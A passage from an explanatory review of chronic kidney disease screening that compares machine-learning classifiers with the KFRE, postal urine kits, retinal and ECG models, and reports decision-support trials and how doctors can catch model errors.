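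The same tension appears when a clinic uses a risk threshold to decide whom to test. Suppose a calibrated model gives each person a risk of either 30% or 4%, and the clinic tests everyone above 10%.

| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 30% risk | 500 | 100 |
| People with a 4% risk | 500 | 900 |
| CKD cases | 170 | 66 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 45% |
| Healthy people flagged | 42% | 7% |
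| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

The model is equally well calibrated in both groups, but it misses more than half the younger cases because most of them are among the 900 younger people at low risk. To find those cases, the clinic would have to lower the threshold for younger people to 4% or less. It would then test 900 more people to find 36 more cases, while leaving 500 older people with the same risk untested.

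For this reason, a single threshold is usually the better starting point when a missed case does the same harm in both groups, and so does a needless test. Different thresholds make sense when the harms or benefits differ between groups. For example, a 45-year-old with early CKD has decades in which treatment can help, while a frail 88-year-old may gain little from a diagnosis. Sensitivity in each group is still worth reporting because it shows where cases are missed and where a more informative test would help most.

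A single threshold treats people equally only if the predicted risks are correct in each group. If doctors record only half the CKD cases in one group, a model calibrated to those records will give its members half their true risk. A 10% threshold would then flag them only when their true risk reached 20%, and a calibration check against the same records would show no error.

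## What a model adds to existing tests and risk equations

A model can be accurate in every group of patients and still be useless, because a clinic can often get the same information another way. The clinic can order creatinine and ACR tests for everyone in the guideline's risk groups, which misses almost no cases among the people who attend and produces the results needed for a diagnosis. To be worth using, a classifier has to find more cases with the same number of tests, or almost as many cases with far fewer. If a clinic is willing to test 100 people to find one case, testing everyone often has the higher net benefit, as the earlier example showed.

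Once a clinic has test results, the alternative to a machine-learning model is a published equation, either CKD-EPI for estimating kidney function or the KFRE for predicting the risk of kidney failure. Both are free and need only a few inputs.

### Estimating kidney function from creatinine

In *The ensemble learning model is not better than the Asian modified CKD-EPI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a model that estimates filtration from age, sex and creatinine, the same inputs as the CKD-EPI equation. The model averages the outputs of a neural network, a support vector machine and a regression formula. They compared the model and a version of CKD-EPI adapted to Asian populations with measured filtration in 158 Chinese patients with CKD. The model's estimate was within 30% of the measured value in 58.9% of patients, against 74.1% for the equation. The model's median error was an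 overestimate of 8.0 points, against 1.0 for the equation.

The model also tended to overestimate low filtration rates and underestimate high ones. On Zhao and colleagues' fitted line, a patient with a true rate of 30 would get an estimate of about 43, and one with a rate of 90 would get about 82. The overestimates are a problem for screening because they make ill people look healthier.

In its original study, the same model's estimates were within 30% of the reference value in 75.1% of patients. Zhao and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the reference method its developers had used. The model was trained to reproduce results from a kidney scan, which measures filtration less accurately than the blood samples used in the new test.

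Machine learning can estimate glomerular filtration rate more accurately than an existing equation on patients similar to those it was trained on. Johnson, Meades and Dickinson (2025), in *A neural network approach to glomerular filtration rate estimation*, trained a network on 80% of 865 examinations and tested it on the rest. Its typical error was at least a quarter smaller than that of the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. But the test patients came from the same source as the training patients, and the equation was not refitted to that source. There is little reason to expect a large and lasting gain from a better algorithm here, because age, sex and creatinine do not show how much muscle a person has.

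### The Kidney Failure Risk Equation

The KFRE is the standard that a progression model has to beat. Navdeep Tangri's team published it in 2011, using records from 8,391 Canadian patients with an eGFR below 60. The four-variable version needs age, sex, eGFR and ACR. *Consensus paper for the standardized laboratory diagnostics of chronic kidney disease*, a 2026 Austrian document, gives the five-year formula for use outside North America:

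risk = 1 − 0.9365^exp(*L*)

*L* = −0.2201 × (age/10 − 7.036) + 0.2467 × (*m* − 0.5642) − 0.5567 × (eGFR/5 − 7.222) + 0.4510 × (ln ACR − 5.137)

Here *m* is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and the ACR is in milligrams per gram. Take a 60-year-old man with an eGFR of 40 and an ACR of 20:

1. The four terms are 0.228, 0.108, −0.433 and −0.966, so *L* is −1.063.
2. The exponential of *L* is 0.345, and 0.9365 raised to that power is 0.978.
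3. His five-year risk of kidney failure is therefore 2.2%.

If his ACR were 200, the risk would be 6.2%. The first result is below KDIGO's 3–5% referral threshold, and the second is above it. A tenfold rise in ACR raises the risk about as much as a 9-point fall in eGFR, so a missing urine test matters a lot to this equation.

Other teams have tested the KFRE far more widely than any machine-learning model for CKD. Marques da Silva, Silveira and colleagues (2026) review these tests, the largest of which covered 31 cohorts, in *Enhancing chronic kidney disease care through risk prediction*. Three more tests appeared in 2026. Créon, Magnani and colleagues (2026) used health records from Stockholm in *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation*. *Planning of kidney replacement therapy in advanced CKD using the KFRE formula* used data from clinics in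 Barcelona and Seville. *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* compared the KFRE with a formula that needs no urine test.

| Patients | Number | AUROC or C-index | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 cohorts in over 30 countries | 721,357 | 0.90 at 2 years, 0.88 at 5 | Too high in some places outside North America |
| Stockholm, eGFR 10–60 | 27,125 | 0.95–0.97 | Too high at 5 years |
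| Albuminuria-free study, patients with an ACR | 26,229 | 0.95 | Too low; observed risk 2.1 times predicted |
| Barcelona and Seville, eGFR under 20 | 503 | 0.82 at 2 years | Slightly too low |

The KFRE ranks patients very well where kidney function varies widely, and less well in the Spanish clinics, where everyone was already close to kidney failure. Its calibration is less dependable. For most patients in Stockholm, the observed five-year risk was a little over half the predicted risk. The main reason is probably that the KFRE ignores death from other causes. The median age there was 75, and within five years 4.7% of the patients had reached dialysis or a transplant, while 30.6% had died without either.

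The KFRE also has a record of use in clinics, which most classifiers lack. Marques da Silva and colleagues describe a Canadian service that began using the equation to sort referrals in 2012. It sent patients with a five-year risk under 3% back to their family doctors unless they had another reason to be seen. The service returned 34% of referrals, and the median wait fell from 230 days in 2011 to 58 days in 2013. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

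In a study of Manitoba residents whom doctors had not yet referred, the KFRE had an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.784 for eGFR cutoffs and 0.712 for doctors' own referral decisions. The gap over eGFR is smaller when the KFRE is also used with a cutoff. The review reports a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 62% at the 3% cutoff, which gives an AUROC of only 0.80, so the 0.900 must describe the full range of scores.

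### Machine learning against the KFRE

Progression models have done somewhat better than the KFRE in direct comparisons. *Machine-learning-based Web system for the prediction of chronic kidney disease progression* (2023) reports a C-index of 0.932 over three years for a Japanese random forest, against 0.905 for the KFRE in the same patients. In the FIDELITY trials, Klinrisk's four-year AUROC was 0.86 and the KFRE's was 0.83.

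Klinrisk has a slight advantage in this comparison, because the KFRE was not built to predict the falls in eGFR that Klinrisk's outcome includes, and it uses two laboratory results instead of some 20. A gain of 0.03 is also about what one urine test adds: in the albuminuria-free study, the KFRE had a C-index of 0.950, and the equation without an ACR had 0.926. A clinic that doesn't routinely measure ACR would probably gain as much by starting to do so as by buying a model.

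The case for KDpredict is stronger. *Predicting the risks of kidney failure and death in adults* introduced it in 2024, using records from Canada, Denmark and Scotland. The software uses cross-validation to choose among regression and machine-learning methods. It takes the same inputs as the KFRE and can also include diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Brown (2024) reports in *Predicting risk of kidney failure and mortality*, a commentary for family doctors, that KDpredict consistently predicted kidney failure better than the KFRE over one to five years in nearly 8,000 Scottish patients with a median age of 77–80.

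KDpredict also estimates the risk of death, and its developers judged it by a score that penalizes predictions for being too high. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation (KFRE) doesn't account for death, so it was bound to do badly on that score in the study's elderly patients. Much of KDpredict's advantage over the KFRE therefore probably comes from accounting for death, which an ordinary regression model can also do.

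Experts interpret this evidence differently. The European Renal Association's scientific advisory board, in *The evolving field of nephrology* (2026), considers machine learning superior to regression equations for predicting new CKD, rapid decline and kidney failure, especially in people at intermediate risk. Van de Putte and Speeckaert conclude that it does not consistently outperform regression equations. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since machine learning often outperforms the equations only slightly, usually with more data or on an outcome the equation was not designed for.

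The Kidney Failure Risk Equation (KFRE) applies only to people with an eGFR below 60, so it cannot pick out undiagnosed people from a clinic's list. The non-AI alternative for screening is to send people a letter and a urine test kit.

### A urine kit by post

van Mil, Kieneker and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of a systematic home-based albuminuria screening programme*, ran a Dutch study called SALINE that did this. They searched the records of ten general practices for people aged 45 to 80 with diabetes, high blood pressure, cardiovascular disease, a lipid disorder or obesity, and searched five pharmacies' records for people taking drugs for those conditions. A random selection received a letter and a device for posting a urine sample to a laboratory. Anyone with a raised ACR had to have a second raised result to count as a case.

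| | Through general practices | Through pharmacies |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 3,802 | 2,578 |
| Returned a sample | 1,524 (40%) | 562 (22%) |
| Confirmed raised ACR | 133 (8.7% of samples) | 34 (6.0%) |

Van Mil and colleagues count 54 of the 133 cases found through general practices as previously unknown, or one new case for every 28 people who sent a sample. Seven of the 54 came from a practice whose records could not show whether an earlier test had been normal or never done. Among the rest, new cases were more common in the 824 participants with no ACR in the past year (39 cases, or one in 21) than in the 441 with a recent normal result (8 cases, or one in 55).

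A practice could therefore improve its yield by writing first to people without a recent test. A classifier has to improve on that rule. Suppose a classifier ranked the 824 untested people and placed 31 of the 39 cases in the top half. The practice would find one case per 13 kits in the top half and one per 52 in the bottom half. If the practice is willing to use 52 kits to find one more case, it should test the bottom half too, and the ranking changes only the order in which it sends letters. If it could afford only 412 kits, testing the top half would find 31 cases, compared with about 20 if it chose people at random.

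Most losses in SALINE came at stages that better selection cannot improve. Six in ten people invited by their practice sent nothing back, and participation was lower in poorer districts. Of the 102 patients referred back to their doctor after a fuller check-up, 54 had a consultation and 24 had their treatment changed. Three of them started an SGLT2 inhibitor. AstraZeneca, which sells one, funded the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

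### Eye photographs

A model might add most for people who have had no kidney tests but have had another examination, such as an eye photograph. Photographs of the retina show small blood vessels directly, and diabetes and high blood pressure damage these vessels much as they damage those in the kidney. Narrowed arteries, widened veins and small hemorrhages in the retina are more common in people with kidney disease. A neural network trained on photographs labeled with each person's eGFR can learn such patterns without anyone specifying them.

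Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Multimodal Retinal Imaging for Systemic Microvascular Phenotyping* that none of these signs is specific to the kidney. The signs also reflect age, diabetes, blood pressure and eye disease, all of which a clinic can learn without a camera. A fair test therefore compares an image-based model with one that uses only those facts. Two groups in their review made that comparison in external cohorts, both for detecting an eGFR below 60.

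| Developers and outside patients | Photographs, original source | Photographs, outside patients | Model without photographs, outside patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabanayagam and colleagues, Singapore | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.83 (risk factors) |
| Sabanayagam and colleagues, Beijing | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 (risk factors) |
| Bhak and colleagues, South Korea | 0.90 | 0.77 | About 0.88 (age, sex and urine dipstick) |

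The retinal photographs performed worse than the risk factors in every comparison. Combining the two did not help either. The combined model scored 0.81 in Singapore and 0.86 in Beijing, below the risk factors alone in both places. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* (2026) reports that only 14% of the people the image model flagged in Singapore and 9% in Beijing had a low eGFR, which the researchers had measured only once.

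A Chinese model from 2021 declined less on new data. Its AUROC was 0.92 at first, 0.89 in another Chinese cohort and 0.87 on smartphone photographs. Its eGFR estimates were off by 11 to 13 points on average, which is too imprecise to tell an eGFR of 55 from one of 65. Evidence on early disease is limited. Gu and colleagues describe the retinal findings in people with an eGFR of 60 to 89 as subtle and inconsistent.

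The best result on early disease comes from DeepDKD, a model for kidney disease in people with diabetes. Its AUROC was 0.84 in development and 0.79 to 0.83 in ten outside datasets totaling 65,406 people. The developers then ran a small prospective study of 325 people with type 2 diabetes, preserved eGFR and a negative dipstick test. Routine checks would not have detected kidney disease in them, but doctors diagnosed it in 98 within three months. DeepDKD had flagged 88 of those 98, compared with 65 for a model using only clinical information.

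That is a real gain, but sensitivity alone doesn't show that the model is useful, because flagging all 325 people would have found all 98. Everyone in the study had diabetes, and the American Diabetes Association already recommends a yearly ACR for that group. With three in ten affected, it would be simpler and better for a clinic to test them all.

Gu and colleagues accept most of this. They see a role for retinal models only when a patient already has a retinal photograph but no recent kidney test results, and they suggest trying the models first in diabetic eye screening.

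### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, which kidney disease alters. The heart muscle often thickens and scars, even in early kidney disease, and failing kidneys disturb blood levels of potassium and calcium, which changes the shape and timing of each beat on the ECG.

The strongest external result is in *Artificial intelligence assessment for early detection and prediction of renal impairment* (2022), which reports an AUROC of 0.86 at the original hospital and 0.91 in 37,190 patients at a second hospital. Although the title refers to early detection, the target was an eGFR below 45, which is well past the early stages. Every patient had an eGFR result from within half an hour of the ECG, so the study did not include people whom doctors had failed to test.

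Holmstrom, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based electrocardiographic screening for chronic kidney disease*, studied a setting closer to screening. They used 247,655 ECGs from a Los Angeles hospital, half of them from patients who never had a creatinine result on file. The label was a diagnosis code within a year of the ECG. The AUROC was 0.77 at the Los Angeles hospital and 0.71 at Stanford.

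The model's performance hardly depended on severity, with an AUROC of 0.75 for mild disease and 0.78 for kidney failure. The result for mild disease is less encouraging than it seems, because only 0.8% of the patients had a code for mild CKD, far below its true frequency. The comparison group must therefore have contained many undiagnosed cases, and the coded patients were those a doctor had already noticed. Performance varied more with age, with an AUROC of 0.84 in people under 60 and 0.71 in older people, whose hearts can look abnormal for more reasons.

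At the threshold Holmstrom and colleagues chose, sensitivity and specificity were both about 70%. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them with CKD, the model would flag 340, finding 70 cases and missing 30. The other 660 people would avoid a test, but one in 22 of them would have CKD.

### Urine strips read by a phone

Smartphone home kits work differently. In the Minuteful test, which Tangri and colleagues give as an example, software reads a urine dipstick from a photograph. It detects a chemical reaction to albumin, one of the two things a doctor would measure anyway, rather than inferring kidney disease from an indirect sign.

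This makes such kits the least speculative use of AI in this field and the least dependent on it. In a program like SALINE, they replace posting a sample to a laboratory. A result still needs confirmation, a urine strip cannot detect a low eGFR when there is no albumin in the urine, and people still have to do the test. A fair trial would compare how many people complete the phone test with how many post a sample.

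### Does a cheap test make a classifier unnecessary?

Most people at risk of chronic kidney disease never get both a creatinine and an ACR test. This is the argument for using classifiers to estimate the results, even though the tests are inexpensive, define the disease and would be more direct. van Mil and colleagues cite a worldwide analysis in which 35% of people with diabetes and 4% of those with high blood pressure had an ACR test within two years. Even in the Dutch practices they studied, 39% of eligible patients had gone 18 months without one, ranging from 17% to 61% between practices.

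A prediction model is mostly the wrong remedy for missed kidney tests in people with diabetes or high blood pressure. These patients are already on a list, and a search will find those without a recent test. Some practices tested more than twice as large a share of their patients as others, presumably without any model, which suggests that reminders and routines matter more. *A Pilot Study of Opportunistic Chronic Kidney Disease Screening in Primary Care* (2025) describes a Spanish attempt of this kind, in which rule-based software prompts for kidney tests on samples that patients are giving for another reason.

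The case for a classifier is stronger where no risk-factor list exists, or where a clinic cannot afford to test everyone on the list. A 45-year-old with no diagnosis who has an ECG before surgery falls outside most risk groups, and the ECG model did best in people under 60. Even in that age group, only 7.5% of the people flagged for mild disease had it according to their records, or about 12 false alarms per case. That could be acceptable when a false alarm leads only to a blood test and a urine test. To find out, researchers would have to give both tests to everyone in such a group, flagged or not, and count the confirmed cases that the risk-factor list would have missed.

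## What clinicians do with a flag and what their oversight can catch

A classifier can flag people whom the risk-factor list misses, but the flag helps them only if doctors and patients act on it. A doctor has to see the flag and order a creatinine and an ACR test. The patient has to turn up, and come back at least three months later if a result is abnormal. The doctor then has to record the diagnosis and treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. Two randomized trials reported in 2026 tested software that prompts doctors through these steps. In both, doctors without the extra prompts did about as well.

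### More alerts, no more testing

The larger trial, ALMA-CKD, took place in Stockholm's public primary care centers, which serve about 800,000 people. Doctors there already used software called ALMA. When a doctor opens a patient's record, ALMA checks the diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions, and displays a window if one of its rules applies. *Study protocol of the ALMA-CKD trial* (Andersson-Emad, Thunholm and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers wrote new rules for five steps: yearly testing, repeating abnormal tests, recording the diagnosis, prescribing and referral.

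Suppose a woman with high blood pressure has had no creatinine or urine albumin test for over a year. The window has a button to order both tests. If her eGFR comes back at 42, a later window offers a repeat test in about three months. If the repeat result is 44, the next window has buttons to record stage 3 CKD and to order a kidney ultrasound.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 centers to get the new rules or carry on as before. Two centers merged four days later, which left 65. The comparison centers already had some kidney alerts, so the trial compared more prompts with fewer. ALMA reminded doctors there to test urine yearly in patients with diabetes, to treat those who had albuminuria, and to record diabetic kidney disease. It also warned them if a patient's eGFR had fallen by more than 20%.

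In *CKD Alerts Did Not Improve Primary Care Screening*, an interview at the Kidney Week conference, Créon (2026) reported that among about 37,000 people due for a creatinine test, 62% had one within 12 months at the centers with the new alerts, compared with 65% at the other centers. For albuminuria, the figures were 42% and 44%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the later steps showed no clear improvement either.

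In their protocol, Andersson-Emad and colleagues chose a sample size that would give them an 85% chance of detecting a rise in creatinine testing from 66% to 79%. That implies a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so the observed difference of −3 points is compatible with anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 5. A 13-point benefit is therefore very unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

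In a second interview, *CKD Alert Design May Limit Clinician Action* (2026), Créon says the alerts plausibly failed because of alert fatigue, meaning that doctors stop reacting when they get too many messages. By my simplest estimate, 37,000 people spread over 65 centers is only two or three newly eligible patients per center per working day, but ALMA issues advice on many other diseases too. The kidney alert also appears as the doctor opens the record, when the patient has usually come about something else.

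Local routine seems to affect creatinine testing far more than the software does. Testing rates ranged from about 27% to 84% between centers, a much larger difference than the one between the two arms. The analysis of how doctors used the alerts is not yet finished.

### How the losses multiply

Clinicians ordered a repeat test for about 60% of the Stockholm patients with a newly discovered low eGFR and about 30% of those with newly discovered albuminuria. Andersson-Emad and colleagues found almost the same rates, 59% and 28%, at the same centers in 2019. Only about 10% of the patients whose laboratory results confirmed CKD had a diagnosis code in their records.

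The table applies these rates to two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people with undiagnosed CKD who are due for a test. The only sign of disease is a low eGFR in one group and a raised ACR in the other. The calculation assumes that doctors test people with CKD as often as people without it, and that every repeat test takes place and confirms CKD.

| Step | Low eGFR | Raised ACR |
|---|---|---|
| Have undiagnosed CKD and are due for a test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
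| Have the test (62% and 42%) | 620 | 420 |
| Have a repeat test ordered (60% and 30%) | 372 | 126 |
| Have the diagnosis recorded (10%) | 37 | 13 |

A classifier adds a step before the first one, so its sensitivity is one more factor in the product. If it flagged 80% of the people with a raised ACR and doctors tested only those it flagged, about 10 of the 1,000 would end up with a diagnosis. A model that flagged 90% would raise this to 11, while doubling the rate of repeat tests with the first model would raise it to 20.

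The last step, recording a diagnosis code, probably looks worse than it is. Créon points out that a missing code does not prove that the doctor was unaware of the disease or not managing it. The code still matters because other doctors and later software rely on it, and developers use it as a label.

*Care Processes and Clinical Responses to Newly Detected Albuminuria* (Créon, Faucon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same region, followed patients further. It identified 215,035 adults with a first raised result between 2010 and 2021. Within a year, 46% had a second test. The rate rose with severity but reached only 70% among people with an ACR of 1,000 or more. Leaving out patients with suspected urinary infections did not change the rates, so those infections do not explain the missing tests.

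Some people who never had a repeat test lost nothing, because their first raised result was temporary. The paper reports that albuminuria persisted in 26% of retested people with diabetes and 16% of those without. However, its other figures imply about 45,000 confirmed cases within 18 months, which fits better if these percentages refer to everyone with a first raised result. In that case, roughly two in five repeat tests confirmed the finding. Under either interpretation, most first results did not persist, and a second test is needed to identify which ones.

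Confirmation did not guarantee treatment. Among people with confirmed severe albuminuria, 34% of those with diabetes and 54% of those without had started neither an SGLT2 inhibitor nor a renin–angiotensin inhibitor within three years. Renin–angiotensin inhibitors are blood pressure drugs that also reduce protein in the urine. Of the people who met the criteria for referral, 28% saw a kidney specialist. The data end in 2021, before SGLT2 inhibitors were widely used for CKD, so prescribing has probably improved since.

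### Training did as much as software in Beijing

*Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care* (Zheng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports the other trial, which took place in 30 centers in one district of Beijing. All 3,390 patients already had evidence of CKD, so the trial tested what doctors do after detection. Kidney specialists trained the staff at every center, and 15 centers also got software in their records system. The software opened a window when a patient's diagnosis was missing, a drug was unsuitable or a complication was severe. Advice on starting kidney-protective drugs and on monitoring appeared only if the doctor clicked for it.

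The table shows the share of patients who met each measure at the start and after six months.

| Measure | Training and software | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of CKD recorded | 59.8% → 81.2% | 48.6% → 76.5% |
| Taking a renin–angiotensin inhibitor | 46.0% → 61.3% | 44.2% → 59.7% |
| Taking an SGLT2 inhibitor | 15.2% → 24.3% | 13.8% → 22.1% |
| LDL cholesterol under control | 55.7% → 82.6% | 55.7% → 81.6% |
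| Blood pressure under control | 49.9% → 49.0% | 45.9% → 48.6% |

Both groups improved on the first four measures, and the software added no detectable benefit. Recorded diagnoses rose by 6.4 points less in the software group because it began with more diagnoses and had less room to improve. It closed 53% of its gap, compared with 54% in the other group, and the odds ratio of 0.91 (95% interval 0.72 to 1.14) shows no clear difference.

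Zheng and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the large centers. However, the diagnosis rate they quote for large centers with the software, 719 of 1,478, appears in their table as the rate for the entire comparison group, so their explanation is hard to check.

The improvement in both groups is also smaller than it looks. The later percentages leave out the 335 patients who did not come back and so could not have had a new prescription recorded. If they are counted as untreated, use of renin–angiotensin inhibitors in the software group rose to 56%, not 61%, which removes about a third of the gain. Zheng and colleagues credit the rest mainly to the training, and they show that it exceeded the trend from 2018 to 2022. But every group received the training, so the trial cannot establish that it was the main cause.

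Doctors rarely used the optional advice, clicking on it 735 times in six months, or about eight times a month per center. The pop-up warnings about unsuitable drugs may have worked better. Among patients with an eGFR below 45, 16% in the software group were taking metformin, a diabetes drug that becomes risky at low kidney function, compared with 24% in the other group. For anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, the figures were 5% and 8%. These were two of many comparisons, with *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.02, so the results are tentative.

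In interviews, doctors gave a reason that fits this pattern. A drug warning prevents immediate harm, whereas a drug that protects the kidneys has no benefit that the doctor or patient can see for years and may soon cause low blood pressure. Doctors also found it difficult to tell patients about a new diagnosis of CKD.

The team had planned to follow the patients for three years and count hospital admissions, but dropped that plan after these results. An earlier American trial, *Pragmatic trial of hospitalization rate in chronic kidney disease* (2024), did count admissions among 11,182 patients with CKD, diabetes and high blood pressure at 141 clinics. The intervention combined an algorithm that searched patients' records with staff who helped the clinics act on the results, and it did not reduce admissions within a year. Andersson-Emad and colleagues reviewed six such trials and found that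 several had increased recorded diagnoses, but most had either not measured patients' health or not improved it.

### Adding the test to a sample the patient is already giving

Two Spanish laboratories placed the prompt where doctors could act on it with almost no effort. In the pilot at a primary care center in San Juan de Alicante, software checked each incoming laboratory request. If the patient was due for kidney screening, it offered the doctor the extra tests on the same samples. In a year, the software picked out 1,892 of the 7,722 people in the target population.

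Of those 1,892 people, 1,774 (94%) completed the tests. Of these, 125 needed a repeat test, which cleared 45 and confirmed CKD in 80. The pilot counted 104 new cases, so the other 24 presumably qualified on earlier results. Doctors recorded a diagnosis for 65 of the 104 (62.5%), compared with 25 new diagnoses in the same period a year earlier. They started or adjusted treatment for about nine in ten, although the pilot's report gives both "90" and "90.4%", which cannot both be right for 104 patients.

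These rates are far better than Stockholm's, but they come from one center whose 15 doctors had helped design the program, and the pilot had no comparison group. The people in the pilot had also already come for a test. Three-quarters of the target population never entered it, because they did not need screening or had no laboratory request that year. Among people under 60 with diabetes, high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease, the software reached only 8%.

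A hospital laboratory in Valencia let the software add the tests itself. *Implementation of a Laboratory-Integrated Clinical Decision Support System for CKD Screening* (Tortosa-Carreres, Acevedo-Galvis and colleagues, 2026) reports on the system's first four months, in which it processed 10,733 requests. It classified 97% of them. Of those, 83.2% needed no action, 15.3% needed monitoring in primary care and 1.6% met the criteria for specialist referral. The laboratory did 15.0% more ACR tests than in the same months of 2025, compared with a 4.1% increase the year before.

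Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues also found missed chances to test for albuminuria in usual care. Of 82 patients whom the software referred for worsening albuminuria, 32 had gone at least two years without an ACR test. In that time, 25 of them had given blood at their primary care center and 14 had also given urine, which a laboratory could have used for the test, but nobody had ordered it.

### The prompts were true, and a model's may not be

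The software in all these studies applied fixed rules. When ALMA tells a doctor that a patient with diabetes has had no urine test for a year, the statement is almost always correct, and the doctor can confirm it in seconds. The trials therefore tested what happens after a flag and did not measure how accurate a learned model would be. Their results are still discouraging for such models, because if doctors often do not act on a reminder they can verify, there is little reason to expect them to act more often on a probability they cannot verify.

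The best counterargument is that a model can be more selective. In a project Navdeep Tangri's team presented in October 2026, Klinrisk flagged about three in ten patients in a large American kidney practice, and more than 180 physicians received quarterly comparisons with their colleagues. Tangri told Halpern that the approach works because it is selective, since a high-risk label means nothing if every patient has it. *CKD Risk Stratification, Payment Models, LLMs Aim to Close Care Gaps* (McNulty, 2026) reports that use of SGLT2 inhibitors among the high-risk patients rose from 30.7% to 37.9%.

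That is a rise of 7 points, but in Beijing, use of the same drugs rose by 8 points in six months at the centers that had no software. Use of SGLT2 inhibitors has been growing quickly, so a change over time cannot separate the effect of the flags from the general trend or the quarterly comparisons. The physicians were also kidney specialists whose patients already had a diagnosis, so their task was quite different from screening.

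### What a doctor can catch

A doctor knows things about the patient that are missing from the record or recorded in a form that software cannot use. Acute illness is the most important of these. Vomiting, diarrhea or too high a dose of a diuretic can lower the eGFR for a few days, as can starting a renin–angiotensin or SGLT2 inhibitor, even though these drugs protect the kidneys in the long run. A classifier that received only the creatinine value would label the drop as disease. The San Juan laboratory printed a reminder of these causes of a temporary drop next to the result on its high-risk reports.

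Doctors in that pilot used their own judgment. Among the 118 people who did not complete the screening, about one in ten had a suspected urinary infection or blood in the urine, either of which would have made the ACR misleading. A doctor can also see when a patient's build makes the eGFR unreliable, and may know that a specialist is already following the patient, so that a referral would waste an appointment.

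Implausible inputs are also easy to catch if the software displays them. In the Boston test of the UCI models, a normal blood albumin of about 4 had probably ended up in the field for the urine albumin grade. A doctor who saw "urine albumin: grade 4" beside a clean urine test would spot the mistake at once, but one who saw only "probability of CKD: 99%" could not, and might well look for a disease the patient did not have.

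Under the Valencia rules, as the paper describes them, one sign of worsening is an ACR that rises by at least 20% at each of three successive measurements, with no minimum level. Samples that pass a preliminary strip test get a stand-in value of 2.9. A patient with values of 2.9, 4, 5 and 7 would appear to meet the rule and could be referred to a specialist, although all four results are normal. Anyone who saw these values would overrule the referral, but someone who saw only the words "chronic progression" would find them alarming.

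### What a doctor cannot see

Doctors are unlikely to notice from their own patients that a model's risk estimates are wrong. Suppose a model gives 20 of a doctor's patients an 18% risk of CKD when their true risk is 6%. The doctor would expect three or four cases and might become suspicious after seeing one or none, but that would happen about one time in ten even if the model was right. If the true risk was 6%, the doctor would still see two or more cases about a third of the time. Few doctors keep such a tally, and detecting miscalibration requires comparing predictions with outcomes in hundreds of patients.

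Missed cases are even harder to catch, because the doctor gets no alert about a patient the model does not flag and so has nothing to review. Requiring a doctor to approve every flag can therefore remove false alarms but cannot recover missed cases. This most harms patients whom the model ranks too low, such as a frail woman whose low muscle mass makes her eGFR look healthy. Her doctor might recognize the problem if something drew attention to her.

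A patient may also get no alert because they were never classified. Of the Valencia requests, 319 had no classification because a sample or a result was missing. If software shows nothing both for these patients and for those at low risk, a doctor will reasonably take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

### Over-reliance on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without the usual scrutiny. It can lead a doctor to act on a wrong flag, or to skip a test because no flag appeared. In screening, the second error is probably more dangerous, because a needless blood test does little harm, while a missed case may go undiagnosed for years.

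Suppose, hypothetically, that doctors without a model would order kidney tests for 50 of every 100 people with undiagnosed CKD, and that a classifier flags 70 of the 100. If the doctors test everyone it flags and keep testing the people they would have tested anyway, they will test about 85, as long as the model's misses are unrelated to their own. If they test only the people it flags, they will test 70. If they also act on only 62% of those flags, they will test about 43, fewer than the 50 they would test without the classifier.

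None of the kidney trials described above measured automation bias. Their doctors had the opposite problem and ignored correct advice. Both problems can occur in the same clinic, because ignoring a prompt and taking the absence of one as reassurance both save time. Tangri and colleagues also worry that clinicians may lose skills after exposure to AI tools, and think the risk is greatest for new staff who have not yet developed their own approach.

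A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect. Researchers would give doctors a set of patient records and randomly attach a correct flag, a wrong flag or no flag to each. The harm done by wrong advice is the difference between doctors' decisions with a wrong flag and with no flag. If doctors order the right test 80% of the time without a flag and 60% of the time with a wrong one, about 80 decisions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice the study would need somewhat more, because decisions by the same doctor resemble one another. It should also include records of people with CKD whom the software labels as low risk, since a screening program would miss that error.

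### Designing the flag so that oversight works

In their 2025 statement of the American Society of Nephrology's position, Tangri and colleagues assume that the physician is always in the loop and that the aim is to benefit patients. They want the field to prioritize putting existing models into practice and evaluating them rigorously, in primary care as well as in kidney clinics. They also caution, in a passage on intensive care, that better prediction does not necessarily mean better care.

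This principle is sound for settling who is responsible, but a physician was involved in every decision in Stockholm. Whether the responsible person can notice an error depends on what the software shows and lets them do.

| Design feature | Error that it can expose |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its date and unit | A value in the wrong field, or a creatinine result from a week of acute illness |
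| A list of missing inputs, and "not assessed" as a separate result | A low risk for someone who has never had an ACR test |
| Repeat tests before any diagnosis | A temporary change in eGFR or ACR |
| An override that asks for a reason | A fault that affects many patients |
| Kidney tests for a random sample of unflagged people | Cases that the model misses |

The repeat test is the feature with the clearest evidence. In San Juan, 45 of the 125 people with abnormal first results did not have CKD, so a system that diagnosed CKD from one result, or from a model's probability, would have mislabeled more than a third of the group. ALMA's button for recording CKD appears only after a second abnormal result, and a classifier's output alone should never make such a button appear.

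Overrides can also reveal problems beyond the individual patient. If six doctors in one week reject a flag because the urine value looks wrong, the data feed is probably at fault, and the hospital can investigate before hundreds of patients are affected. This works only if doctors can give a reason in a second or two. The Stockholm researchers planned to count how many doctors switched ALMA off, which is a cruder signal of the same kind.

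A clinic could invite flagged and randomly chosen patients for testing from a single list that doesn't mark which is which. Automation bias would not affect the results, because neither the doctor nor the patient would know what the model had predicted.

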